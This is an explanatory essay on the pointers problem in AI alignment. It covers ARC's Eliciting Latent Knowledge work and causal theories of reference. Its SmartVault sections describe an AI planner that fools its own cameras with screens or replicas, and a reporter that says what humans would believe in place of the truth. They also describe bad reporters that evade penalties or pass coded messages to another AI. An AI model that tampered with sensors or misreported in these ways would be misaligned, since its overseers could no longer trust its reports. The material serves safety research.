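Another reader borrowed an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's work on intention. Someone walks into a room and kisses their girlfriend, who is also the tallest woman there. An observer who knew nothing else about people couldn't tell from the kiss whether the person meant to kiss their girlfriend or the tallest woman in the room. Watching the person in many rooms would help, provided the girlfriend wasn't always the tallest. The same difficulty arises in telling "diamond" from "diamond-like object" in a vault that has never held a fake.

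The last failure Wentworth describes comes from wrong models. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt had warned that if an AI treats human values as a latent variable in its own model, errors elsewhere in that model can badly distort what it infers about them. Wentworth thinks the problem is worse, because the inputs to human values are variables in the human's model. Engineers can improve the AI's model, but they can't choose the human's. For example, an AI with a perfect model of medicine could still be given a request about humours, which don't exist.

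### Demski's five problems

People who discussed Wentworth's post often had different problems in mind. Demski separates five problems. They all matter because of Goodhart's law, which here means that strongly optimising an approximation to what you value usually goes wrong unless the approximation is very close.

| Problem | What is missing |
|---|---|
| Amplified values | An account of what it would mean for people to evaluate options better than they now can |
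| Compressed pointers | A small amount of information that would get an AI to learn human values, since nobody can write them all down |
| Identifiability | Data that single out one set of values |
| Ontology mismatch | A way to pursue human values in a model built from different concepts |
| Wireheading and manipulation | Something to stop the AI from changing people's values into ones that are easier to satisfy |

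Demski thinks Wentworth is mainly describing ontology mismatch, and partly the amplified values problem. The unreported genocide example mostly illustrates the amplified values problem. You can't inspect a whole universe, so even an AI with a perfect model of your judgement would choose worlds that look good to you, whether or not they are.

Identifying a person's values from their behaviour is a separate problem. Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, showed that behaviour always fits many combinations of values and ways of choosing. Someone who picks tea over coffee may want tea and choose well, or want coffee and choose as badly as possible. Preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out the second one, because reversing both the values and the way of choosing adds very little complexity.

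Some theorems recover a unique utility function from an agent's choices, but Demski points out that they need far more choices than anyone ever makes. The statistician Leonard Savage's theorem, for instance, uses preferences over every possible way of assigning outcomes to states of the world, many of which are nonsensical. Even with all this information, an AI would recover a utility function written in the human's variables, so it would still face the ontology mismatch.

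### Kosoy's learning user

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, reviewed Wentworth's post and judged its question important but not very new. Kosoy considers it very similar to de Blanc's problem of ontological crises. De Blanc studied one agent that changes its model, whereas Wentworth studies a utility function that has to pass from a user to an AI.

Kosoy's main criticism is that Wentworth gives the user a fixed world model. Real users learn, so we should think of them as starting with a prior, which spreads probability over many hypotheses about the world. The user's utility function then has to make sense under every hypothesis, including the true one.

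Kosoy sketched how this could work. We start with an "ontological model", which has a set of states *S* and a reward *r* for each state, but leaves much about how the states change unspecified. Each hypothesis *h* has its own, usually more detailed, states. It also comes with an interpretation map *m* that assigns each of these a state in *S*, in such a way that the changes *h* predicts are ones the ontological model allows. The reward for a detailed state *t* is then

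r(m(t)).

In the vault example, *S* might contain only "diamond present" and "diamond absent". One hypothesis might describe classical atoms and another quantum fields, each with a rule for when its atoms or fields count as a diamond. Unlike AIXI-atomic, an agent built this way could discover quantum physics and still have a goal.

The pointers problem remains, however, in the interpretation maps. Two hypotheses could predict the same observations in every case while one maps a glass replica to "diamond present" and the other maps it to "diamond absent". No evidence could favour either, so the agent's behaviour would depend on which it thought more likely at the start. Kosoy's sketch leaves open what an agent can be guaranteed to learn when observations can't distinguish between hypotheses.

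Kosoy agrees with Demski that the AI should adopt the user's prior as well as the user's utility function. Otherwise it might make plans that the user has no reason to trust. For example, the user would reject the plans of an AI that believed the moon was made of blue cheese, even if it had the user's values exactly right.

This raises the question of how an AI with the user's own prior could do better than the user. Kosoy answers that the AI observes and acts in different ways from the user. For example, it may have a computer it can program, which in effect lets it consider a richer set of hypotheses.

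### Does understanding English solve it?

One commenter on Wentworth's post argued that an advanced AI will understand very well what people mean by English words, so we could find the variable in its model that matches one of ours by describing the concept in a sentence. Getting the AI to care about that variable would be a separate "motivation problem". For example, an alien may agree with you about what human happiness is and still not care whether humans are happy. This problem is very different from the one posed by a child who believes in ghosts.

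Wentworth replied with the example of an AI trained to maximise how often a person pushes a button. The person promises to push it in exchange for a fusion power generator design. The AI may know exactly what the person means, yet supply a design with side effects that the person won't notice until after pushing the button. Even if the right variable exists somewhere in the AI, people need to know which one it is, or have some other way of singling it out, when they build the training signal.

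The commenter objected that this makes a pointer depend on the machine. For an alien that already obeys commands, a precise English sentence would be enough. Another alien might need labelled examples and rewards, and a third might need brain surgery. Wentworth answered that each case still involves the same task of singling out what we want and nothing else. The sentence has to cover everything the alien wouldn't guess, the rewards have to be for the right thing, and the surgeon has to find the right neurons. He accepted that making a system follow a specification is a further problem.

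The commenter's distinction seems right, and Wentworth partly concedes it in reply. But solving the motivation problem would not be enough, because someone who could make an AI care about any variable would still have to choose between "diamond" and "diamond-like object".

Other readers questioned whether the AI's concepts would match ours. One suggested that its concept of a fusion generator might contain only what makes fusion efficient, while ours includes safety. Another wrote, after large language models had appeared, that the problem had more or less been solved, because you can ask such a model to pass the butter and it will correctly identify the butter you mean. This is good evidence that a machine can learn to use many human concepts in ordinary situations, but weaker evidence about unusual ones, such as a convincing fake, where concepts that normally apply to the same things no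 longer do.

### What the idealisation leaves out

*Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* (2026), which explains Wentworth's approach, says that a brain's behaviour is often close to that of a Bayesian model, though anyone who looked inside the brain wouldn't find a tidy causal graph. But a model can predict someone's behaviour well without showing that any particular variable in it is what the person values. The paper also uses "latent" more broadly than most statisticians would. Even a ball in plain view is latent, because the eyes receive only light and the brain has to infer the ball.

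One commenter doubts that people have a unique set of values. The fraction 22/7 is a good approximation to pi and 355/113 is a better one, but neither is the true fraction for pi. Similarly, there may be many reasonable models of what a person values, and the best one may depend on its purpose. Wentworth replied with the example of a robot whose programmer wrote a utility function into its code. We could describe the robot's goals differently at the level of circuits or atoms, but "the utility function I wrote" still refers to one definite thing. The example doesn't show that "what this person values" is equally definite, because nobody wrote a utility function for people.

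The clean boundary around the agent in Wentworth's model also leaves out manipulation, the last of Demski's five problems. An AI in this model can mislead a person but can't change what they value.

An AI may also have no reason to form some human concepts. Wentworth's *The Plan* (2025) proposes looking through an AI's internal concepts for a good goal to give it. A commenter objects that concepts like love and humour may come easily to humans only because of the kind of minds humans have. If so, an AI could understand trees and temperature much as we do and still have no concept that closely matches love.

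The 2020 model also has a fixed *u*, although people learn about their own values and sometimes change them. Wentworth and David Lorell discussed this in *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024). Harry Potter doesn't exist, but we can discover facts about him because many books and films fit together as depictions of one boy. Wentworth and Lorell think we can similarly learn about our values, which are not a physical thing in the world, from the reward signals in our brains, provided those signals fit together as the product of one consistent set of values. On this view, a person's values have no referent in the world, even if the things that person values do.

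This gives a way to distinguish a change in values from a change in beliefs about them. If having a child changes what someone finds rewarding for years afterwards, their values have changed. If someone who thought they wanted power finds that they hate mistreating others to get it, and would always have hated it, they have only learned something about their existing values. A drug rush is more like a malfunction, and provides no new information about the person's values.

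It isn't always clear whether values have changed. Rats normally dislike very salty food but seek it out when they are short of salt. One commenter thinks it is more helpful to say that the rats always valued a stable internal balance than to say that their values changed. The reply was that their values have changed only if two sets of values explain the rewards more compactly than one set does.

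## The SmartVault: a planner that can fool its own cameras

A medieval patient who wants balanced humours may be asking for something that doesn't exist. "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" is a much clearer question, but a machine guarding the diamond might still answer it falsely. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) looked for a training method that would make such a machine answer truthfully. They wrote it for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on alignment theory.

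The example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with sensors and machinery that can stop even very sophisticated thieves. Its owner can watch the diamond through a camera but can't operate the machinery, so an AI does that. The AI's predictor forecasts what the camera will show next, given the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions. People judge how good the forecast footage looks, and another model learns to predict their judgements. The AI then searches through many sequences of actions and carries out the one whose footage should look best.

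The score depends only on the footage, so the search will rank a screen in front of the camera above a real defence whenever the screen produces the right picture more reliably. This can happen even if the AI has no desire to deceive anyone.

More cameras would help, especially if they watched each other, but a good enough planner might fool them all. Christiano and colleagues dislike the idea of an owner having to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the security system. They would rather ask the predictor whether the footage shows what is really happening. If the answer were "no", the owner could reject the plan without understanding how it fools the cameras.

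### What the predictor "knows"

Suppose the predictor forecasts that the camera will show a diamond for a week, and that a corner of the picture will then peel away. It would be unlikely to get this right without tracking the screen internally. In this sense the predictor "knows" about the screen, even though people watching the footage can't tell it is there during the first week.

Christiano and colleagues list signs that together make a convincing case that an AI knows the answer to a question, but they don't define knowledge. The question must be about something definite in the world, whose effects people roughly understand. The AI must be able to predict how people use the relevant words. Some feature of its computation must vary reliably with the thing in question, and this link must be part of why its forecasts are accurate.

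Some thefts would not meet these conditions. If the screen is perfect and nobody ever looks behind it, the footage will be the same wherever the diamond is. The predictor may then never work out the diamond's location, in which case there is no knowledge of it to elicit.

Christiano and colleagues also set borderline cases aside. If an AI assembles a strawberry from scratch, there may be no clear answer to whether it is really a strawberry, but they would still want to know that it didn't grow on a plant. If someone secretly swaps a chair for an identical one, it would be plainly wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. They think truthful answers to simple questions like these may be enough to keep people safe while they work out the harder ones.

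This makes the problem easier to study, but it takes for granted what "diamond" refers to. The report assumes that the question has a right answer and looks for a way to train a machine to give that answer.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

The designers add a "reporter", a component that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language. They train it on cases that people fully understand. For example, they can let a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is clumsy and obvious. They hope that a reporter that learns to answer easy questions correctly will also answer hard ones truthfully.

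To see how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues imagine that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables joined by arrows, with a rule that gives the probability of each variable's values, given the values of the variables whose arrows point to it. The two nets may contain different variables. The human's might have a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's might instead have a variable for what is at each point in space.

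A reporter could use the predictor's net in two ways. The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human ones. It could go through the points in space, find the diamond, and check whether that point is in the vault. The human simulator takes only the actions and the forecast footage from the predictor, and works out what a human who saw them would believe. If *z* stands for the predictor's variables, *h* for the human's, *v* for the footage and *a* for the actions, the two reporters work like this:

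Direct translator: z → c(z) → answer

Human simulator: z → (v, a) → P(h | v, a) → answer

Here *c* is the rule that translates the predictor's variables into human ones, and P(h | v, a) is what a human would believe after seeing the footage and the actions. The table gives both reporters' answers to "Is the diamond in the vault?" in four invented cases.

| What happens | Used in training? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
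|---|---|---|---|
| The vault locks a thief out | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | Yes | No | No |
| A thief takes it and tapes a crooked photograph over the lens | Yes | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect screen | No | No | Yes |

The two reporters give the same answers in every training case, so they have the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces. More cases of the same kind won't change that, so training could produce either reporter. If it produces the human simulator, the planner is again rewarded for plans that fool people.

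The tie depends on perfect labels. As in Yudkowsky's strawberry example, any mistake in the labels would favour the human simulator, because it would copy the mistake. But Christiano and colleagues think the problem is hard enough without such mistakes and mostly assume there are none.

### Better labels

ARC studies proposals through a game between an imaginary "builder", who suggests a training method, and an imaginary "breaker", who describes a possible situation in which the method would produce a bad reporter. The builder can argue that the situation is impossible, but not that it is unlikely.

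The builder might first try to get labels that a human watching the footage couldn't produce. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then reports what really happened. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could find. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and uses 9, while an observer checks 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing. A reporter that copies the observer will now make mistakes in training, which should favour the direct translator.

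But a better human simulator could check all 100 flaws. It would still reason with human concepts, only more thoroughly than any human does, and would match the operator's labels. It would fail later, when the AI exploited something about transistors that no human understands.

The next proposal is to improve human understanding by having AI assistants do science and explain the results, so that the operator could use and label more advanced tricks. Christiano and colleagues assume, generously, that the assistants are honest and competent. The breaker replies that training a network may be a more efficient way to acquire some kinds of knowledge than doing science. For instance, building an AI that can explain why a protein folds as it does may take far more resources than building one that only predicts the shape. ARC wants a method that takes few resources beyond those needed to train the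 original AI, since developers might not use a more demanding one. Within that limit, the assistants may never discover everything the predictor has learned.

So the builder suggests that people adopt the best available model directly. A procedure called imitative generalisation searches for the change to the human's Bayes net that would let people predict the footage best. People then use the improved net to label the training cases.

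This fails if the best net has no variable for "diamond". People could use the net to predict every pixel and still not know how to tell from it whether the diamond is there. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the code of a simulation of our universe from the aliens who run it. With enough study, we might find ourselves in the simulation, and the right match between its variables and everyday objects might then seem obvious. But nobody has described how people would recognise the right match in an arbitrary model. This is the ontology identification problem again, except that a human, not a diamond maximizer, has to find the diamond in an unfamiliar model.

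This mismatch can arise without new physics. In the report's most realistic version, a trained network may do some of its thinking in a messy way that has no short explanation in human terms and is neither more nor less abstract than ours. Christiano and colleagues were unsure how much of the remaining difficulty this accounted for, and suggested it could be 50% or 5%.

### Penalties on the reporter

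If the labels can't separate the two reporters, the designers could try to make training prefer the direct translator for some other reason. Instead of minimising only the error *L* on the labelled questions, training could minimise

L(reporter) + λ · C(reporter),

where *C* is a penalty and λ sets how much it counts. As *L* is the same for both reporters, training should choose the one with the lower *C*. The task is to find a *C* that is always lower for the direct translator.

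An obvious way to favor the direct translator is to penalize complexity. The human simulator has to contain a model of how people think about the world, whereas the direct translator only needs something like a dictionary. The breaker responds by making the predictor bigger. The human simulator's complexity stays the same, because it depends on the human's model. But the dictionary may keep growing, because it has to translate fields into atoms, then molecules, and eventually people in a room. At some point the dictionary becomes more complex than the human simulator.

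Penalising computation time is more likely to work. To answer even one question, the human simulator has to work out everything a human would conclude from the footage, while the direct translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out. But lookups in a net with ten trillion variables may also be slow, and the training cases may not require much reasoning from the human simulator. Very hard cases don't necessarily help, since neither reporter could decode an encrypted message, for example. Christiano and colleagues think that a cleverly chosen set of training cases might still give the direct translator a lasting advantage.

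The designers could also penalise the reporter for using variables that come late in the predictor's computation. The human simulator needs the forecast footage, which comes last. Suppose a thief puts up a screen that rips long afterwards. The direct translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but the human simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether the camera will show the rip.

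The breaker reverses the order of events, so that the thief rigs the camera first and takes the diamond only if nobody can notice. What people will believe is then settled before what happens to the diamond. A reporter can therefore save time by answering "yes" as soon as it finds either that the diamond will stay or that people will think it has stayed.

The designers could penalise a reporter more heavily the more predictors it works with. The direct translator would produce nonsense if someone rearranged the predictor's variables, whereas the human simulator would work with any predictor that represented the actions and footage in the same way.

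A bad reporter can get round this by checking which predictor it is attached to. If it is the expected one, the reporter simulates a human, and otherwise it outputs nonsense. It then works with exactly one predictor, as the direct translator does. The reporter has to store a description of the predictor to make this check, but the description may be short even if the predictor is enormous, just as a few laws of physics can describe the behaviour of a vast number of atoms.

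The last penalty is for inconsistent answers. If two situations are almost identical but tampering is visible in only one, a reporter that mentions tampering only in that one looks suspicious. Christiano and colleagues reply that a bad reporter could also learn to look consistent, though they say this argument is far from conclusive.

### Sensors the planner doesn't know about

Many readers of the report thought of adding a second set of sensors and keeping their readings out of the predictor's training. People would see the extra readings before they labelled each case, and would notice some tampering that the first camera missed. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* (ELK is short for "eliciting latent knowledge") replies that the reporter could learn to simulate a human who sees all the sensors. The AI might notice the hidden sensors, or guess where they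 are from what its designers did in the past.

Designers can also use hidden sensors without a reporter, by comparing the two sets of readings. The planner gets no credit for fooling the hidden sensors, so it has no reason to try, and a mismatch would reveal tampering. This alarm has two weaknesses. A single screen or glass replica may fool both sets of sensors by accident. And if the designers keep changing the system until the alarm stops going off, they may end up with a system whose tampering the alarm can't detect.

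In a more elaborate proposal, the designers train a model to predict what any sensor would show, given a description of it. They install sensors at random to get training data, then ask the model for predictions about thousands of sensors they never install. But every sensor described in the training data was real. If the model can detect that a sensor doesn't exist, it may treat the description as a sign that something odd has happened to the data, and its prediction may be of little use.

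An AI could also suggest experiments, such as building an X-ray machine to check whether the vault is empty. But the experiment might itself tamper with the sensors and create false evidence that something is wrong. The designers could trust only short experiments, on the assumption that revealing old tampering takes fewer steps than faking it. The Alignment Research Center gives a case where this fails. Suppose that tampering for 10N + 100 steps takes N steps to undo. After 200 steps of tampering, an experiment can reveal it in 10. After 1,100 steps it takes 100, which is long enough for the AI to fake the evidence from scratch, so the designers would distrust the experiment and the vault with the most tampering would look the safest.

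Finally, designers could look for plans that closely resemble obvious tampering. A plan that puts a picture of a diamond on the camera should be very similar to one that puts up a picture of a cat. ARC's counterexample is an AI that first installs a device that cuts the AI's power unless its next 50,000 actions match a code it has chosen. Any change to the plan then leads to no tampering, so small changes can't produce the obvious version. The example is very contrived, and ARC says only that such failures are possible, not likely.

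### The prize

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to take the builder's role and propose solutions. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. Another 24 proposals received honourable mentions worth $1,000 each, bringing the total to $274,000. A proposal won a prize if it got past all the counterexamples ARC had listed so far. ARC then described new counterexamples that defeated the winning proposals, so none of the prizes was for a solution.

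The largest group of winning proposals would reward a reporter for being useful to a second AI, for instance by helping it guess the predictor's internal state. The direct translator's answers contain more information about that state than the human simulator's. But a reporter could also pass information to the other AI in code, by giving arbitrary answers about things humans can't check from the footage, such as the dark side of the moon. The designers could ban irrelevant questions, but whenever tampering is possible, the footage leaves some relevant questions open too.

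Sam Marks proposed rewarding reporters whose answers change smoothly. Suppose that in a series of thefts, the screen goes up in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, and finally between two frames of video. The direct translator gives nearly the same answer each time. The human simulator answers "no" until the screen goes up too fast to see, then switches to "yes". The proposal would work well if similar situations always had similar representations in the predictor. But a predictor might store its beliefs as sentences, and adding the word "not" to a sentence barely changes the representation while greatly changing the situation it describes.

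Other winners proposed training a series of reporters for gradually more powerful predictors. The first predictor would be so simple that direct translation was the easiest way to answer, and each new reporter would need only a small change from the last. Many machine-learning researchers similarly hope that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest. ARC objects that a predictor may suddenly start using a second, quite different way of predicting the world. The reporter would then need to learn a completely new translation, which might be harder than simulating a human.

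### Looking for the usual reason

In the year after the report, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) moved to an approach that doesn't require finding the predictor's diamond variable. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* starts from cases in which the diamond appears safe because it is safe. Researchers look for an explanation of why the predictor so often forecasts a picture of a diamond in these cases. When the predictor forecasts such a picture for a new plan, they check whether the same explanation applies.

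Normally a diamond looks the same from one frame to the next because light bounces off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps it for a replica between two frames, the picture stays the same because the thief copied the diamond's appearance. Even an atom-for-atom replica would fail the test, because a stable arrangement of atoms would no longer be the reason the picture stayed the same.

The proposed test allows for a little unnoticed tampering in the training cases. Suppose there are several separate reasons why the diamond can appear safe, and reason *k* accounts for a share pₖ of the cases. The researchers choose a small number ε that is larger than any plausible share for tampering. They call a set of reasons *S* "plausibly good" if it accounts for nearly all the cases:

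Σ pₖ (for k in S) ≥ (1 − ε) · Σ pₖ (for all k).

For a new plan, they look at all the plausibly good sets and pick the one that explains the picture least well. The plan passes if even that set explains the picture.

For example, suppose the diamond appears safe in 95% of cases because nobody tried to steal it, in 4.9% because a defence worked, and in 0.1% because of unnoticed tampering. Let ε be 1%. A set that excludes the tampering cases still covers 99.9%, so it is plausibly good, and a plan that relies on tampering fails the test. A set that excludes the defence cases covers only 95.1%, which is too little, so a plan that relies on a defence passes.

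Now suppose nobody attempted a robbery during training. The defences then account for almost none of the cases, and a plan to stop a thief looks as suspicious as a plan to rig the camera, which is a serious fault in a security system. Jacob Hilton of ARC named such false alarms among the most worrying objections to the agenda in a comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. That post began a critical series by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher. Hilton (2025) recommended the series to readers in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*.

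ARC's suggested remedy uses two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If nobody tries to steal the diamond, or a defence stops the thief, both sensors give good readings because the diamond is safe. A thief who takes the diamond has to rig the camera and the plate separately, and the good readings are then not caused by the diamond being safe. Researchers could look for the earliest point at which the normal causes of the two readings meet, and treat that point as "the diamond is safe". This would identify the diamond by its place in a network of causes, without labels. ARC put the idea mostly on hold until it had a better account of what an explanation is.

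Another possible remedy relies on half-finished tampering being easy to spot. If we delete half the actions from a tampering plan, one camera may show a diamond and another an empty pedestal. With half of an honest plan, a thief may get the diamond, but the cameras will still agree with each other. But the cameras may also disagree if we delete half of an honest plan to stop a thief from rigging them.

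By 2026 this work had largely stopped. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account from June by researcher Michael Winer, describes mechanistic anomaly detection as optional and "mostly on the back burner". Winer writes that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it. ARC now concentrates on predicting a network's behaviour from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, without running it on sample inputs.

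Christiano, who returned to run ARC in 2026, still expects explanations to help designers reward a good reading only when it has the right cause. But in *Returning to ARC* he says ARC has spent little time on this recently, because finding the explanations is probably harder. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks existing alignment and control methods have a 20–30% chance of breaking down before then, and he sees ARC's work as a backup in case they do. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports Christiano's view that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

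### Is the test too strict?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) rejects a method as soon as someone describes a possible case in which it clearly fails, however unlikely that case is. One strange predictor is therefore enough to rule out a method that would work on every predictor anyone ever trains. ARC acknowledges that it may completely miss methods that exploit important features of realistic models.

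Christiano and colleagues give two main reasons for accepting this drawback. A method that works on today's systems might fail soon after AI surpasses humans, perhaps with little warning and no time to find another. The standard also makes research faster, because people can test many ideas on paper in the time it would take to run one experiment. They admit that no real network is a tidy Bayes net, but they think a messier one would probably make honest reporting harder. They also argue that it would be odd for a method to work on messy networks but fail on a tidy one.

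The first reason justifies wanting a method that passes, but it doesn't show that a method that fails is useless. Most of the counterexamples assume that simulating a human is simpler or faster than translating. Nobody has shown this for any real predictor, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) thinks it is probably false of small ones. ARC suggested testing ideas in toy worlds, such as a grid with a diamond, two cameras and a robber, but expected ordinary training to produce an honest reporter there. Success in toy worlds, or on the vault benchmark that researchers have since built, is therefore only weak evidence that a method will work on much more powerful systems.

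There may also be no method that can pass. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. He and his coauthors had begun to suspect that there was no fundamental obstacle, only a series of technical ones. Five years later, still no solution meets their standard, and a 2026 impossibility theorem limits what feedback alone can achieve.

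## Causal theories of reference applied to learned variables

The SmartVault's owner wants to know whether the diamond is still there, and people trying to build an honest reporter assume that this question is about the diamond. Philosophers have spent decades asking what makes a word or a thought about one thing and not another. Many of them give causal theories, on which a state refers to something because of the role that thing played in producing the state.

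### Names and chains of use

Saul Kripke gave the best-known version of the causal theory in lectures at Princeton in 1970, published as *Naming and Necessity*. He argues against the view that a name refers to whatever fits the descriptions a speaker associates with it. Most people who have heard of the logician Kurt Gödel know only that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. If an unknown man, Schmidt, had really found the proof, the description would fit Schmidt, but people who said "Gödel" would still be talking about Gödel.

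In Kripke's alternative, parents name a baby and talk about the baby to their friends, and the name spreads from person to person. Someone at the far end of the chain can refer to the physicist Richard Feynman even if they don't remember where they heard of him and can't tell him from Murray Gell-Mann. Speaks (2018), in *Kripke's alternative picture of reference (91-97)*, splits this into two questions, how a name first gets its reference and how it keeps it.

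A name can get its reference by pointing or by a description. Kripke's example of the second is Neptune, which the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier could have named before anyone had seen it, as the planet disturbing the orbits of certain others. A latent variable can enter a model in much the same way, as the unseen cause of something observed. (Le Verrier later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit by another planet, Vulcan, which doesn't exist.)

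To keep the reference, each person who picks up the name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. Someone who likes the sound of "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has a causal connection to the emperor, but the wrong kind. A chain can also stop preserving reference without anyone intending it to. "Santa Claus" traces back to a real saint, but children who use the name probably aren't referring to him. Kripke offers this as a better picture of reference, not as a full set of conditions for it.

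On a causal theory, a variable would refer to diamonds, roughly, if someone attached a label to diamonds and every later step, from the labeller to the training data to the variable, preserved the label's reference. Suppose the vault's owner points at the stone and says "diamond", the trainers label their cases with that word, and training ties a variable to the label. If each step preserves the reference, the variable refers to diamonds whether the planner plans to post a guard, swap in a glass replica, or put a screen in front of the camera. When the variable activates for the replica, it is wrong, like someone who points at Gell-Mann and says "Feynman".

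It is doubtful that every training step passes on a variable's reference, though a designer would like that to be true. Training adjusts numbers to reduce an error and involves no intention to preserve that reference. Kripke admits that his account assumes such intentions.

The answer is also less useful than it looks. Kripke's speaker refers to Feynman without being able to recognise him. Similarly, a planner's variable could refer to diamonds and still activate for every piece of cut glass. The planner would then accept a replica in exchange for a diamond.

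### The same substance

"Diamond" is a word for a kind of stuff, and *The meaning of 'meaning'* (Putnam, 1975) gives a related account of such words. Putnam imagines Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes is a complicated compound, XYZ, which looks and tastes like water. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told XYZ from H₂O, and an English speaker on Earth and their double on Twin Earth could have had exactly the same thoughts and feelings. Putnam holds that "water" still referred to H₂O when the speaker on Earth used it and to XYZ when the double did.

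His reason is that someone who points at a glass and says "this is water" means the word to apply to whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass. Scientists may take a long time to find out whether something is the same liquid, and they can get it wrong. The definition also presupposes that the glass contains the same stuff as most of what people call water, so the speaker withdraws it if the glass turns out to contain gin.

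A variable meets Putnam's condition for referring to diamond if most of the samples that shaped it were diamond. It then refers to anything that is the same substance as those samples, which excludes glass that looks like diamond. If an identical machine on Twin Earth learned from another mineral that its sensors couldn't distinguish from diamond, the two networks would contain the same numbers, but on Putnam's account their variables would refer to different minerals. Reading every number in both networks wouldn't reveal this difference.

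Pointing leaves open what kind of thing is meant. An owner who points into the vault is pointing at a lump of carbon, a shiny object and, for the machine, a picture from a camera. Human speakers narrow this down by saying or assuming "this liquid" or "this substance". Training cases include no such instruction. The samples are all the same substance and also the same sort of picture. If the relation that matters is "same sort of picture", the variable also refers to the replica and the screen.

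### The replica and the screen in philosophical form

Kripke and Putnam both begin with people who can already mean things by what they say. Other philosophers have tried to explain how a state in a brain or a machine could be about something without relying on that ability. The simplest proposal, which Jerry Fodor calls the crude causal theory, is that a symbol stands for whatever reliably causes it. *Covariance II* gives two problems with this theory. Some things other than cats cause the "cat" symbol, and some cats don't cause it.

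The first of these is the disjunction problem. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, a fox in bad light triggers someone's "dog" symbol. We want to call this a mistake. But because foxes in bad light also cause the symbol, it could mean "dog or fox in bad light", which would make this use correct. A theory that always assigns the broader meaning makes mistakes impossible.

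The distality problem arises because a symbol has causes at different points along one causal chain. A dog casts an image on the retina, and the image triggers the symbol. The dog and the image both cause the symbol, so a causal theory has to explain why the symbol means the dog and not the image.

The two ways of cheating in the vault are examples of the disjunction and distality problems. The replica poses the disjunction problem because "a diamond-like object is present" means "a diamond or a good enough fake is present". The screen poses the distality problem because the diamond affects the variable through the camera image, which the planner can produce without the diamond.

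Roche and Sober ask in *Disjunction and Distality* whether probabilities alone could solve both problems. Suppose we recorded whether a variable in the planner's model was on or off on each of 1,000 days (the numbers are invented).

- On 900 days the diamond was present, the camera showed it, and the variable was on.
- On 50 days the diamond was present but the lens was fogged. The variable stayed on for 40 of them.
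- On 20 days there was a glass replica. On 10 of them it looked right to the camera and the variable was on, and on the other 10 it looked dull and the variable was off.
- On 5 days a screen hid an empty vault, and the variable was on.
- On 25 days the vault was visibly empty, and the variable was off.

| Candidate for what the variable means | How often the variable is on when the candidate is true | How often the candidate is true when the variable is on |
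|---|---|---|
| A diamond is present | 98.9% | 98.4% |
| A diamond or a replica is present | 97.9% | 99.5% |
| The camera shows a diamond | 100% | 95.8% |

One theory Roche and Sober consider is that a state means whatever makes it most likely, which is the candidate with the highest figure in the middle column. This theory can exclude replicas from the variable's meaning. The figure for "a diamond or a replica" is an average of the figures for diamonds and for replicas, so the figure for "diamond" is higher whenever diamonds turn the variable on more reliably than replicas do. But the theory picks the camera image over the diamond. If the diamond can affect the variable only through the image, the image's figure will always be at least as high as the diamond's.

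Another theory is that a state means whatever is most likely to be true when the state occurs, which is the candidate with the highest figure in the last column. The diamond scores higher than the camera image here, because the variable was often right when the lens was fogged. But the theory implies that the state means "a diamond or a replica", which is true whenever a diamond is present and so can never be less probable than "a diamond". No candidate has the highest figure in both columns, so a theory that required both would assign the state no meaning.

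Roche and Sober examine eight basic theories of this kind and 240 combinations of them. Their tests are lenient, since a theory passes each one if it gives the right answer for even one possible set of probabilities. Some pass the disjunction test and some pass the distality test, but none passes both. This is good evidence that a table of how often a variable occurs with various things, however large, can't determine what the variable means. A theory would also need something else, such as history or laws of nature.

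Causal theories also have difficulty with planning. Roche and Sober note that a causal theory excludes propositions about the future, because the future can't cause a present state. When a planner predicts that the diamond will be in the vault next week, next week's diamond has had no effect on the planner's variable for it. A causal theorist has to establish what the variable means when the model is tracking the present, and then assume that it means the same when the model predicts the future.

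### Normal conditions and training periods

A causal theory could appeal to normal conditions, as Dennis Stampe did in 1977. Twelve rings in a tree stump mean twelve years of growth, as long as the weather was normal. Similarly, "dog" could mean whatever causes it in good light at a sensible distance. In the vault, this rules out replicas and screens if we can call them abnormal, but it doesn't rule out the camera image, which is also present under normal conditions. The variable might also mean "diamond under normal conditions", in which case it wouldn't represent anything about what is behind a screen.

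Fred Dretske based a theory of meaning on information. A signal carries the information that something is so only if, given the signal and the background conditions, the probability that it is so is exactly 1. A signal that meets this condition can't be wrong, so Dretske applied the condition only to a period of training. Whatever a state carried information about during training is what it means afterwards, when it can be mistaken.

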